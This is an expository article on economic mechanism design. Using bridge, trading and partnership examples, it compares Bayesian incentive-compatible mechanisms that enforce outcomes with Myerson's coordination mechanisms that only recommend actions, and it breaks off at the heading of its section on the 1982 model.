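# Fixing outcomes or recommending actions: Myerson's coordination mechanisms, Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanisms and the revelation principle

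## Games with private information, and two ways to guide them

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for making decisions among people who each know something the others do not. In examples from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), insurance sellers overstate their costs to raise the price, and people who would gain from a joint project understate the gain to pay less towards it. A rule that relies on people's reports must account for their incentives to misreport. It also matters whether the rule can impose a decision or only recommend one.

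Suppose two drivers reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each knows how urgent their own trip is, but not how urgent the other's is. In one version, an authority controls a gate at each end. It asks both drivers how urgent their trips are, then opens one gate. Here the authority allocates the first crossing, but it could instead allocate a radio licence or a painting. It enforces who crosses first and can also enforce a toll, so the drivers decide only what to report.

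The other version has no gates. An adviser takes the same two reports by telephone, then privately tells each driver to go or to wait. The adviser can't enforce this, so a driver who hears "wait" can still drive on. The advice works only if each driver wants to follow it after hearing it.

### The pieces of the model

Suppose crossing first is worth 10 to an urgent driver and 4 to a relaxed one, and crossing second is worth 0 to either. If both drive on, they jam the bridge and lose 10 each. If both wait, they lose 1 each.

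A player's *type* is whatever that player privately knows, here "urgent" or "relaxed". The *prior* is the probability that everyone assigns to the possible types before learning their own. In this example, each driver is urgent with probability one half, independently of the other. A *Bayesian game*, a model the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, consists of players, actions, types, a prior and payoffs. The bridge without gates or an adviser is a Bayesian game in which each driver knows their own urgency, guesses at the other's, and chooses to go or wait.

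A strategy in such a game is a plan from types to actions. Strategies $\sigma$ form a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* if no type of any player gains by changing alone. That is, for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every other action $d_i$,

$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i(\sigma(t),t)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i(d_i,\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}),t),$$

where $t_{-i}$ stands for the other players' types, $p$ for the prior and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. On the bridge, "driver 1 always goes, driver 2 always waits" is an equilibrium. Driver 2 may be in a great hurry, but waiting still beats a jam. The plan takes no account of urgency, and the drivers' total payoff averages 7. If the more urgent driver always went first the average would be 8.5. That figure is the *first best*: the highest total payoff available if all types were known and all actions could be enforced.

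Leonid Hurwicz, who began the field, defined a *mechanism* as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). In a simple mechanism for the gates, the authority opens the gate for whoever reports "urgent", tosses a coin if the reports match, and charges 3 to anyone who reports "urgent". If the other driver is honest, reporting "urgent" raises a driver's chance of going first from one quarter to three quarters. An urgent driver gains 5 from that and pays 3. A relaxed driver would gain only 2, so honesty is an equilibrium and the more urgent driver goes first. The total is 8.5 if the toll counts as income to the authority rather than a loss.

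The toll works because the authority has committed to its rule. *Commitment* means that whoever runs the mechanism announces the rule before hearing any reports and then keeps to it. If the authority raised the toll to 7 after hearing "urgent", everyone would soon report "relaxed".

A *mediator* receives private reports and sends private recommendations, like the adviser on the telephone. Suppose the adviser uses the same rule as the authority but cannot charge a toll. Drivers would obey, since one who hears "wait" infers that the other has heard "go". But a relaxed driver would lie, because doing so now brings the gain of 2 without paying a toll. Drivers would also obey an adviser who ignored the reports and tossed a coin, but the average would return to 7.

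### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists use *adverse selection* for the problem of getting people to report honestly, and *moral hazard* for the problem of getting them to act as the plan requires when others cannot observe what they do. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* treats pure moral hazard as the case where the agent has no private information, and pure adverse selection as the case where the agent only decides whether to take part. The gated bridge involves only adverse selection, while on the ungated bridge the adviser has to secure both honesty and obedience.

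Two examples in Myerson (2007), *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, show that the difference can reverse a conclusion. In one, a project needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses the position succeeds a quarter of the time and gets private benefits worth 30. With diligence, the project's expected return is 20 more than it costs. But investors cannot observe diligence, so they have to motivate it with a payment $w$ for success. If the manager has no wealth to forfeit, the manager will be diligent only when $\tfrac12 w \ge 30 + \tfrac14 w$, which means $w$ must be at least 120. The investors then expect to receive 120, pay the manager 60 and spend 100 on capital. Because they would lose 40 on average, they do not fund the project, even though it is worthwhile.

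In another version of the example, the two probabilities reflect the manager's talent, which only the manager knows, and there is nothing to steal. Investors can ask managers whether they are talented, fund those who say yes, and pay them no more than the normal cost of their time. An untalented manager then gains nothing by lying. Full efficiency is possible, but it requires that people tell the truth when they are indifferent and that managers earn nothing extra from being funded. Myerson points out that if investors compete for projects until their own expected profit is zero, the surplus goes to managers, which gives the untalented a reason to imitate the talented.

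### What counts as efficient, and when to judge it

The first best is often too strict a standard, since there may be no rule that achieves it when people can lie, disobey or stay away. A mechanism is *incentive-efficient* if no other incentive-compatible mechanism would be better for everyone. That comparison can depend on whether one judges welfare *ex ante*, before anyone knows their type; at the *interim* stage, when each player knows only their own; or *ex post*, when all types are known.

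The three differ in a trading example from Myerson. A seller values an object at \$0 or \$80, and a buyer values it at \$20 or \$100, each with probability one half. The \$0 seller and the \$100 buyer are "weak", since they would accept more prices, and the other two types are "strong". Trade is worthwhile unless both are strong. A mediator takes private reports and proposes terms, and Myerson assumes that the traders accept any proposal that leaves neither worse off.

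Splitting the difference between the two reported values fails, though it looks fair, because a weak seller gains by claiming to be strong. A weak seller who reports truthfully sells for \$10 or \$50 and expects a profit of \$30. If the same seller claims to be strong, trade happens only half the time, but at \$90, so the expected profit is \$45.

So consider plans of another form. Two weak traders trade at \$50. If exactly one trader is strong, they trade with probability $q$, at a price that leaves the weak one a profit of $y$. A weak trader is honest only if

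$$\tfrac12 qy+\tfrac12\cdot 50\;\ge\;\tfrac12 q(100-y),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q\le \frac{25}{50-y}.$$

Strong traders must also not lose by taking part (the *participation constraint*), which requires $y\le 20$. Trade in every worthwhile case would require $q=1$ and therefore $y\ge 25$, so the strong trader would refuse to take part. The best of these plans has $y=20$ and $q=5/6$. The table compares it with two others that Myerson works out.

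| Weak trader's margin, $y$ | Chance of trade, $q$ | Strong type expects | Weak type expects | Each trader expects ex ante | Chance that a worthwhile trade fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$20 | 5/6 | \$0 | \$33.33 | \$16.67 | 1/12 |
| \$10 | 5/8 | \$3.13 | \$28.13 | \$15.63 | 3/16 |
| \$0 | 1/2 | \$5 | \$25 | \$15 | 1/4 |

The top row is the best of the three ex ante, and no incentive-compatible plan would give both traders more. But a seller who already knows he is strong prefers the bottom row, which gives him \$5, to the top row, which gives him nothing. At the interim stage all three plans are incentive-efficient, so moving from one to another hurts some type. Every plan is wasteful ex post, because it sometimes forbids a trade that the reports show would benefit both sides, but this waste is needed to keep weak traders honest.

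The top row also depends on the mediator keeping the reports confidential. A weak seller who learned that the buyer had admitted being weak would claim to be strong, because a five-in-six chance of \$80 beats \$50 for certain.

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which welfare is measured and in whether incentive constraints are recognised. They also gave an example in which the people concerned might unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. The timing of agreement therefore matters, because people will compare ex ante payoffs only if they agree on a rule before learning their types. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how far contracts can secure efficiency when private information interacts with the timing of commitment.

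### From Hayek to Myerson

The theory grew out of the argument over socialism between the wars. Economists could show that free markets allocate goods efficiently under certain conditions, but as Myerson notes, this did not rule out that a command economy could do equally well. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that one should compare economic institutions by how well they communicate information scattered among many people. Hurwicz turned this into mathematics. According to VoxEU (2007), he asked how a planner should decide when the quality of the decision depends on information spread among a number of people. He defined a mechanism in 1960, and much of the early work concerned how much communication and computation mechanisms require. In 1972 he added a strict form of incentive compatibility, which required honesty to be each person's best choice whatever the others did. He also proved that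 in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism that met this requirement and left nobody worse off for taking part could guarantee an efficient outcome.

Two further ideas came from outside this line of work. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, writing on voting in 1973, gave the first version of the revelation principle: whatever people achieve in equilibrium under some mechanism, they can also achieve under one in which they report their types and honesty is an equilibrium. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, in which each player finds it worthwhile to follow a private recommendation. Several economists independently extended Gibbard's result to Bayes-Nash equilibrium: Bengt Holmström in a 1977 thesis, Robert Rosenthal in 1978, Roger Myerson in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin in the same year. Harris and Townsend (1981), in *Resource Allocation Under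 Asymmetric Information*, reached it while looking for a general way to characterise efficient allocations when information is unevenly held. Myerson's *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982) combined Gibbard's and Aumann's ideas in one model with both private information and private decisions. Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the economics prize in 2007.

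### Terms, and what is in dispute

The 1982 model covers both versions of the bridge. *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* describes it using a set $D_0$ of enforceable actions and, for each player $i$, a set $D_i$ of actions that the player controls. With gates, the choice of who crosses first belongs to $D_0$ and the drivers control nothing. With only a telephone, $D_0$ offers no choice and each $D_i$ contains "go" and "wait". Many real cases mix the two. For example, an employer may be able to enforce a wage but not effort. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also describe the general version as one in which agents control some components of the outcome.

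Myerson calls every plan in this family a *coordination mechanism*, and calls it incentive-compatible when honesty and obedience form an equilibrium. (Computer scientists also use the term for local scheduling rules on shared machines, which is unrelated.) Here, "coordination mechanism" keeps Myerson's wider sense and covers both kinds of plan. To make the comparison between them clear, "Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism", or BIC mechanism, will mean only a rule that turns reports into an enforced outcome and makes honest reporting a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

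Much of the theory of auctions and public goods assumes that outcomes can be enforced. Its defenders can argue that fixing the outcome is the right model because a government that sells a licence or levies a tax can impose the result, so there is no point in modelling disobedience. The opposing view is that recommending actions is the more general model, since a Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) mechanism is a coordination mechanism in which the players control nothing after they report. A further claim is that, for either kind of mechanism, one can study only direct mechanisms without loss, with people being honest and, where they have actions to choose, obedient.

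Which model suits a given problem depends on more than generality. A regulator who can enforce outcomes may learn little from a theory of advice, while a theory of enforcement can badly mislead an adviser who lacks that power. The claim about honest direct mechanisms is a theorem, so the dispute is over its assumptions: that the mediator keeps its word, that people can tell it whatever they know, and that they play the equilibrium the designer intended.

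## Mechanisms that fix the outcome, and when they are efficient

The authority that controls the gates on the bridge does not need the drivers to obey, so it can achieve anything the adviser on the telephone can by imposing the actions the adviser would have recommended. It can also impose plans that the drivers would have ignored as advice. The other argument for fixing outcomes comes from theorems on what an authority can achieve when it can also attach payments to reports. Under some conditions it reaches the first best. Where it can't, the theorems often give the exact size of the loss.

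### Honest reporting as an inequality

Write $t_i$ for player $i$'s type, as before, and $t=(t_i,t_{-i})$ for everyone's. The mechanism has a decision rule $x(t)$, which picks a decision for every collection of reports, and payments $m_i(t)$, which player $i$ receives (or makes, if the number is negative). Suppose that player $i$'s payoff is $v_i(x,t_i)+m_i$, so that a unit of money is always worth the same and nobody minds risk. Economists call such payoffs *quasi-linear*. The mechanism is BIC if, for every player $i$, every true type $t_i$ and every false report $\hat t_i$,

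$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\big[v_i(x(t),t_i)+m_i(t)\big]\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\big[v_i(x(\hat t_i,t_{-i}),t_i)+m_i(\hat t_i,t_{-i})\big].$$

The left side is type $t_i$'s expected payoff from telling the truth, and the right side is its expected payoff from claiming to be $\hat t_i$. Both sides use the true type's valuation of the decision and its beliefs about the others, so a lie changes only the decision and the payment. Both sides also assume that the others report honestly, so the inequality does not guarantee that truth-telling is best for a player who suspects them of lying.

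In 1972 Hurwicz imposed a stricter requirement, which does not average over the others' types. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* if the bracket on the left is at least as large as the one on the right for each $t_{-i}$ separately. A player then doesn't need to form beliefs about the others' types or trust them to be honest. The plan with $q=5/6$ in Myerson's trading example is BIC but does not meet this requirement, because a weak seller who knew that the buyer was weak would lie.

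Requiring dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, the stricter property, often entails little loss. Kushnir shows, for a class of environments, that any BIC mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives every agent the same interim expected payoff and generates at least as much total surplus. But two mechanisms with the same expected payoffs can set very different payments for the same reports, which matters when the players have to balance a budget.

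### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms

Let $x^*(t)$ be the decision that maximises the total value $\sum_i v_i(x,t_i)$. William Vickrey in 1961, Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 developed payments that make honesty dominant while the mechanism carries out $x^*$. In Groves's general form they are

$$m_i(t)=\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(x^*(t),t_j)+h_i(t_{-i}).$$

The sum pays player $i$ the value that the others get from the decision, according to their reports. Player $i$'s payoff is therefore $i$'s own value plus the others' reported values, plus a term $h_i$ that $i$'s report cannot change. The mechanism picks the decision with the largest reported total, so a truthful report from player $i$ makes it maximise $i$'s payoff, whatever the others report.

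In the most familiar version, $h_i$ subtracts what the others would have had without $i$, so each player pays for the loss their presence causes the others. With a single object for sale, this is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the object at 6, bids 6 and faces a rival bid of 2 wins it for 2. Bidding 5 would give the same result, while bidding 1 would lose the object and the gain of 4 from buying it.

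The payments in these mechanisms may not balance. Suppose the two bidders own the object together, and each values it at 2 or 6 with equal probability. The winner's payment has to leave the partnership, because if it went to the loser, the loser would have a reason to bid higher. The payment is 2 three quarters of the time and 6 otherwise, so on average the partnership loses 3 of the 5 that the object is worth to the winner. Between a buyer and a seller, the mechanism runs a deficit instead. Whenever they trade, the buyer pays the seller's value $s$, the seller receives the buyer's value $b$, and somebody else must cover the difference, $b-s$. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that efficient mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy all take Groves's form, and that in general their budgets do not balance.

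The choice of $h_i$ still gives a designer some control over the deficit. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The fiscal limits of efficient trade*, look for the efficient, dominant-strategy mechanism with the smallest worst-case deficit, given that each type must expect to gain from taking part. Take a buyer and a seller whose values are both uniform between 0 and 1. In the mechanism just described the deficit can reach 1. The improved one starts from the price of ½, at which a large market of such traders would clear. The buyer pays an extra $(\tfrac12-s)^+-\tfrac18$ and the seller an extra $(b-\tfrac12)^+-\tfrac18$, where $z^+$ means $z$ or zero, whichever is larger. Neither trader can influence their own charge, so honesty stays dominant, and each charge averages zero, so it puts nobody off. The deficit becomes

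$$(b-s)^+-(\tfrac12-s)^+-(b-\tfrac12)^+ +\tfrac14\;\le\;\tfrac14 .$$

The worst-case deficit falls from 1 to ¼, but the average deficit stays at ⅙. No choice of charges can lower the average without making some type unwilling to participate.

### Expected-externality payments

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, found that the budget problem comes from insisting on dominant strategies. If the mechanism may use the players' beliefs, and the inequality has to hold only on average, the payments can balance. Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same idea, also in print in 1979. Let

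$$E_i(t_i)=\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i})\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(x^*(t),t_j)$$

be the value that the others can expect when player $i$ reports $t_i$. With $n$ players, the payments are

$$m_i(t)=E_i(t_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}E_j(t_j).$$

Groves paid each player the others' actual value, while these payments use the others' expected value. If types are independent and the others are honest, the player's expected payoff is still the expected total value plus a term their report can't change, so honesty is still best. Unlike Groves's payment, $E_i$ depends only on player $i$'s report. The others can therefore fund it without changing their own incentives, and the payments sum to zero whatever the reports.

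The two partners who value an object at 2 or 6 can use this formula. If a partner reports 2, the other gets the object when their value is 6 and by a coin toss when it is 2, which is worth $E(2)=3.5$ on average. If the partner reports 6, the other gets the object only if their value is also 6 and they win the toss, which is worth $E(6)=1.5$ on average. When the reports differ, the partner who reported 6 therefore takes the object and pays the other 2. When the reports match, a coin toss decides who gets the object and no money changes hands.

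| Partner's value | Expects if honest | Expects if lying | Half share is worth | Whole object is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 |

A partner with the low value who lies either pays 2 for an object worth 2 or gives up a payment of 2 for half a chance at the object. A partner with the high value who lies gives up a profit of 4 for half a chance at 6, or half a chance at 6 for a payment of 2. Each of these lies costs 1. (Honesty therefore happens to be dominant here, since two widely spaced values leave some slack. With a continuum of values the formula generally secures it only on average.)

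The object always goes to whoever values it more, and the payments between the two people balance. The formula does not ensure that people will agree to use it, but this hardly matters if the two can sign a contract before learning their types. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out that they can then use these payments to reach the first best and divide the expected surplus however they like with a transfer at the start. This is probably the best argument for fixing outcomes, but it holds only if the parties stay bound after one of them learns that the contract will lose them money.

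### Ownership and the right to refuse

If the partners already know their values, whether each accepts a rule depends on how much of the object they own. With half shares, both types gain 0.5 from the rule in the table, so both agree to it. A sole owner who values the object at 6 would refuse, because they would get 3.5 under the rule and 6 by keeping the object.

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, worked out which ownership shares allow an efficient rule that every partner accepts. They consider $n$ partners with shares $r_i$, whose values come independently from one distribution $F$ with a positive density. Efficiency gives the asset to the highest value, so a partner with value $u$ gets it with probability $G(u)=F(u)^{n-1}$. The partner who is hardest to please is the one for whom this probability equals the share already held, that is, the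 one whose value $u_i^*$ satisfies $G(u_i^*)=r_i$. On average that partner neither buys nor sells. They have no reason to exaggerate their value or to understate it, so the rule does not have to pay them for honesty, and they gain less than any other type does. An efficient dissolution exists if and only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\int_{u_i^*}^{\bar u}\big(1-F(u)\big)\,u\,dG(u)-\int_{\underline u}^{u_i^*}F(u)\,u\,dG(u)\right]\ge 0,$$

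where $\underline u$ and $\bar u$ are the lowest and highest possible values.

For two partners with values uniform between 0 and 1, the condition reduces to $r_1^2+r_2^2\le\tfrac23$, so the larger share can be at most 79 per cent. The limit rises to 82 per cent with 20 partners and to 88 per cent with 200. For every distribution, equal shares satisfy the condition and sole ownership violates it. This is because a sole owner can only sell, and so always wants to overstate the value, while a half owner might buy or sell, and so has to weigh the gain from overstating it as a seller against the gain from understating it as a buyer.

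Cramton and colleagues also give a bidding game that dissolves a partnership efficiently whenever that is possible. Each partner bids, the highest bidder takes the asset, and each pays their own bid less the average of the others' bids. Before the bidding, side-payments compensate those with large shares. Many partnership agreements instead let one side name a price at which the other must either buy or sell. The side that names the price will usually choose one that differs from its true value, so the asset sometimes goes to the partner who values it less. The US Federal Communications Commission once proposed to allocate cellular-telephone licences by lottery. A lottery creates a sole owner, and resale cannot then guarantee efficiency. The applicants, who each had an equal chance of winning, would have done better to pool their chances and bid among themselves.

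### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A seller and a buyer are a partnership in which one side owns everything. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, had already proved the impossibility for that case. The seller's value $s$ has distribution $F$ and density $f$ on $[\underline s,\bar s]$, and the buyer's value $b$ has distribution $G$ and density $g$ on $[\underline b,\bar b]$. They assume that:

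- the two values are independent, and both densities are continuous and positive throughout their intervals
- the interiors of the two intervals overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not
- both traders have quasi-linear payoffs
- each trader, knowing their own value, can refuse to take part
- nobody outside the trade contributes money.

Under these assumptions, no BIC mechanism transfers the object in exactly those cases where the buyer values it more than the seller does. By the revelation principle, no equilibrium of any bargaining procedure the traders could use does so either.

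The proof first asks how much profit each type must make. Let $q(s,b)$ be the probability of trade. A buyer whose value is slightly higher than another's could copy the other's report, and would then profit by the extra value whenever trade took place. To keep buyers honest, the mechanism must let the buyer's expected profit rise with $b$ at a rate equal to the chance of trading. The seller's expected profit must likewise fall as $s$ rises. This fixes the profit of every type once one knows the profit of the two worst-off types, the buyer with value $\underline b$ and the seller with value $\bar s$. Without outside money, the profits of both traders must add up to the gains from trade. Putting the two facts together gives

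$$U_B(\underline b)+U_S(\bar s)=\iint\left[\left(b-\frac{1-G(b)}{g(b)}\right)-\left(s+\frac{F(s)}{f(s)}\right)\right]q(s,b)\,f(s)\,g(b)\,ds\,db .$$

The fractions measure the profits that the mechanism has to leave to other types for the sake of honesty. Now put in the efficient rule, with $q=1$ when $b>s$ and $q=0$ otherwise. The right side simplifies to

$$-\int_{\underline b}^{\bar s}\big(1-G(z)\big)F(z)\,dz ,$$

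which is negative whenever the intervals overlap. At least one of the worst-off types then expects a loss and refuses. The integral is also the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible.

When the two values have the same range, an efficient mechanism has to give both the buyer and the seller, on average, an amount equal to the whole gain from trade. The trade produces that gain only once, so a subsidy has to cover the second amount. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected gain is ⅙, and so is the subsidy.

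Without the subsidy, the best mechanism for the uniform case allows trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. This rules out seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders still get 27/32 of the first-best gains, about 84 per cent. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied a game that achieves this result. Both traders name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. A broker who controls the trade and keeps the profit would reduce the gains further, since the most profitable rule allows trade only when the gap is at least ½.

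### What changes when ownership changes

The theorem assumes that values can fall anywhere in an interval. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Similarly, a sole owner of the 2-or-6 object could post a price of 4. But efficient trade becomes impossible again if even a small positive density covers the intervals between these possible values.

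Isolated values do not always help either. In Myerson's trading example, where the seller's value is \$0 or \$80 and the buyer's is \$20 or \$100, even the best plan loses some worthwhile trades. The loss is small, since the traders together expect \$33.33 out of a possible \$35. Efficient trade would need an outside subsidy averaging \$5. The mediator would have to add \$20 whenever the seller's value was \$0 and the buyer's was \$100, so that the seller received \$60 and the buyer paid \$40.

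Myerson notes that the symmetric plans remain incentive-efficient even when plans may treat the two sides differently. A plan in this larger class consists of eight numbers, a probability and a price for each of the four pairs of types. He also notes that the search is still a linear programming problem if one works with the product of probability and price.

Reversing the ownership makes efficient trade possible, which no change of plan could do. Suppose the person whose value is \$20 or \$100 owns the object, and the person whose value is \$0 or \$80 is the possible buyer. Then only the \$20 owner and the \$80 buyer should trade. A fixed price of \$50 suits them both, and in every other case at least one side declines. The original arrangement had no such price, because a \$0 seller and a \$20 buyer need one below \$20, while an \$80 seller and a \$100 buyer need one above \$80.

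Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if transactions had no costs, free trade would lead to an efficient allocation regardless of who owned what at the start. Myerson treats incentive constraints as a source of such costs. On this view, an authority that cannot design a better bargaining rule may still be able to choose a better initial allocation of ownership.

### How much efficiency is lost

The impossibility theorem does less damage to the case for fixed outcomes because the second best still secures a substantial share of the gains from trade. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that for any independent distributions of non-negative values with finite expected gains, the best BIC mechanism with voluntary participation and no subsidy secures at least half of the first-best gains. Earlier work had placed the guarantee somewhere between 0.317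 and 0.736. No guarantee above one half is possible, because Liu and colleagues construct cases that come arbitrarily close to it. These cases put extra probability on the lowest possible seller's value and the highest possible buyer's value. When those two types meet, their trade produces a surplus of money that helps fund other trades, but there isn't enough to cover the pairs in the middle. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one half to a general class of markets with many buyers, sellers and goods.

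Much simpler mechanisms can sometimes match that figure. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that if the seller's median value is below the buyer's, a well-chosen fixed price loses at most half of the gains from trade. A fixed price also makes honesty a dominant strategy and always balances the budget.

Larger markets do better still. According to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), if $k$ trades are worthwhile, a mechanism can give up the least profitable one and keep at least $1-1/k$ of the gains. Gresik and Satterthwaite explain that in a large market no trader affects the price, so nobody has a reason to misreport. With uniform values and six traders on each side, they found that the market could realise 99.31 per cent of the gains. Public goods, by contrast, are harder to provide efficiently in larger groups. When thousands of people must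 decide whether to build a bridge, one person's report almost never changes the decision, so everyone is tempted to understate the bridge's value to them in order to pay less. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that honest reports then require subsidies larger than the budget allows.

The theorem also depends on its assumption about payoffs. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two traders can trade efficiently despite their private information if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if the value they put on money changes enough with their wealth. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion meet this condition. The theorem is therefore a safer guide to firms trading small items than to a family selling its house.

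### When types are correlated

So far the players' types have been independent. If they are correlated, a player's type gives information about the others' types, and a designer can exploit that. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, identified exactly when a seller can earn as much from an auction as if they knew what every bidder was willing to pay.

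Suppose two bidders each value an object at 2 or 6, both values are equally likely, and the bidders have the same value 80 per cent of the time. The seller runs a second-price auction. A bidder with value 2 makes no profit. A bidder with value 6 makes a profit of 4 if the other's value is 2, which happens a fifth of the time, so the expected profit is 0.8. The seller now adds an entry fee that depends only on the other bidder's report. Each bidder pays 1.07 if the other reports 6 and receives 0.27 if the other reports 2. A bidder with value 2 will probably face another bidder with value 2, and on average pays nothing. A bidder with value 6 pays 0.8 on average, which is the whole expected profit. Since neither bidder can affect their own fee, reporting truthfully remains a dominant strategy. The object goes to a bidder who values it most, both bidders are just willing to take part, and the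 seller collects the entire surplus on average.

R. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny generalised the idea. *Elicitability* (2025) explains that the problem is to find a fee whose expected amount, for each type, equals what that type would gain from the mechanism. Such fees can also pay for efficient trade between a buyer and a seller, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem depends on its assumption of independence.

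The trouble is that the fees grow without limit as the correlation weakens.

| Chance that the bidders have the same value | Fee if the other reports 6 | Fee if the other reports 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.07 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 4.80 | −3.20 |
| 51% | 49.98 | −48.02 |

In the last row, bidders for an object worth at most 6 to them must first accept a bet of about 50 on each other's values. Bidders who dislike risk will stay away, and those who don't have 50 cannot pay if they lose. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Jacques Robert with the proof that full extraction fails under either risk aversion or limited liability. The seller must also know the correlation very precisely. If the true figure in the last row were 52 per cent, a bidder with value 6 would expect to lose about 1 and would refuse to enter.

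Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, object to the model's assumption that a bidder's belief about the other bidder reveals the bidder's own value. The fee relies on this assumption. If some bidders with value 6 held the same beliefs as bidders with value 2, no fee could charge the value-6 bidders more. They show that the claim that extraction is almost always possible depends on how one describes the family of possible priors, and fails in families where beliefs need not determine preferences. The extraction theorem is therefore better evidence of how much the independence assumption matters than of what a real seller could earn.

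### After the reports

In all of these models, the players make no further decisions after they report. The authority transfers the object and the money, and these transfers determine the payoffs. That may be a reasonable approximation for a radio licence or a landing slot. But suppose the object the two partners share is a small firm, and it is worth 6 to one of them only if the other stays on for a year and trains the staff properly. The BIC inequality has no term for the quality of the training, and although the rule can transfer the firm and enforce the payment of 2, it cannot enforce careful training that nobody else observes.

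## Myerson's coordination mechanisms, which recommend actions

A mediator can recommend the careful training that the partners' contract cannot enforce, and can set the payments and the advice given to other people so that the partner who does the training wants to follow the recommendation. Myerson's 1982 model includes such choices as well as the decisions that an authority can enforce. The case for treating it as the general model is easiest to see in a game where the players have nothing to report and nobody can enforce anything, but a mediator can still make both players better off.

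### Correlated equilibrium

Myerson adapts an example from Aumann's 1974 article. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

Both players would do well at bottom-left, but neither would stick to it. If player 1 expects "left", she gets 5 instead of 4 by playing "top", and player 2 has the same incentive to switch to "right". The game has three Nash equilibria. Two are top-left and bottom-right, which each favour one player. In the third, each player chooses between the two actions with equal probability, so all four cells are equally likely and each player's expected payoff is 2.5.

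A public coin toss improves on this. The players agree to play top-left if it lands heads and bottom-right if it lands tails. Once the coin has landed, each knows what the other will do and has no reason to deviate. The plan avoids the worthless cell and gives each player an expected payoff of 3, but it also rules out bottom-left.

A mediator can get them there some of the time by picking one of the three non-zero cells, each with probability 1/3, and telling player 1 only the row and player 2 only the column. Whether each player obeys depends on what they can infer from their recommendation.

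| Recommendation | What the player infers | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hears "top" | Player 2 heard "left" | 5 | 4 |
| Player 1 hears "bottom" | Player 2 heard "left" or "right", with equal chances | (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 | (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 |
| Player 2 hears "left" | Player 1 heard "top" or "bottom", with equal chances | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 | (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 |
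| Player 2 hears "right" | Player 1 heard "bottom" | 5 | 4 |

Nobody gains by disobeying, and each player expects (5 + 4 + 1)/3, or 3.33. The plan works because the recommendations are private. If the mediator announced that the cell was bottom-left, player 1 would switch to "top". When player 1 hears only "bottom", there is an even chance that player 2 will play "right".

A *correlated equilibrium* is any probability distribution $\mu$ over action profiles that passes this test. For every player $i$, every recommended action $d_i$ and every alternative $e_i$,

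$$\sum_{d_{-i}}\mu(d)\,\big[u_i(d)-u_i(d_{-i},e_i)\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

Dividing by the probability that player $i$ hears $d_i$ turns the sum into the expected loss from disobeying, given what the player has heard.

The same test shows that the players cannot both get more than 3.33. Player 1 obeys "bottom" only if bottom-right is at least as likely as bottom-left, and player 2 obeys "left" only if top-left is at least as likely as bottom-left. So bottom-left can have a probability of at most 1/3. It gives the players a total of 8, and no other cell gives them more than 6, so their expected total cannot exceed 6.67.

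### The 1982 model

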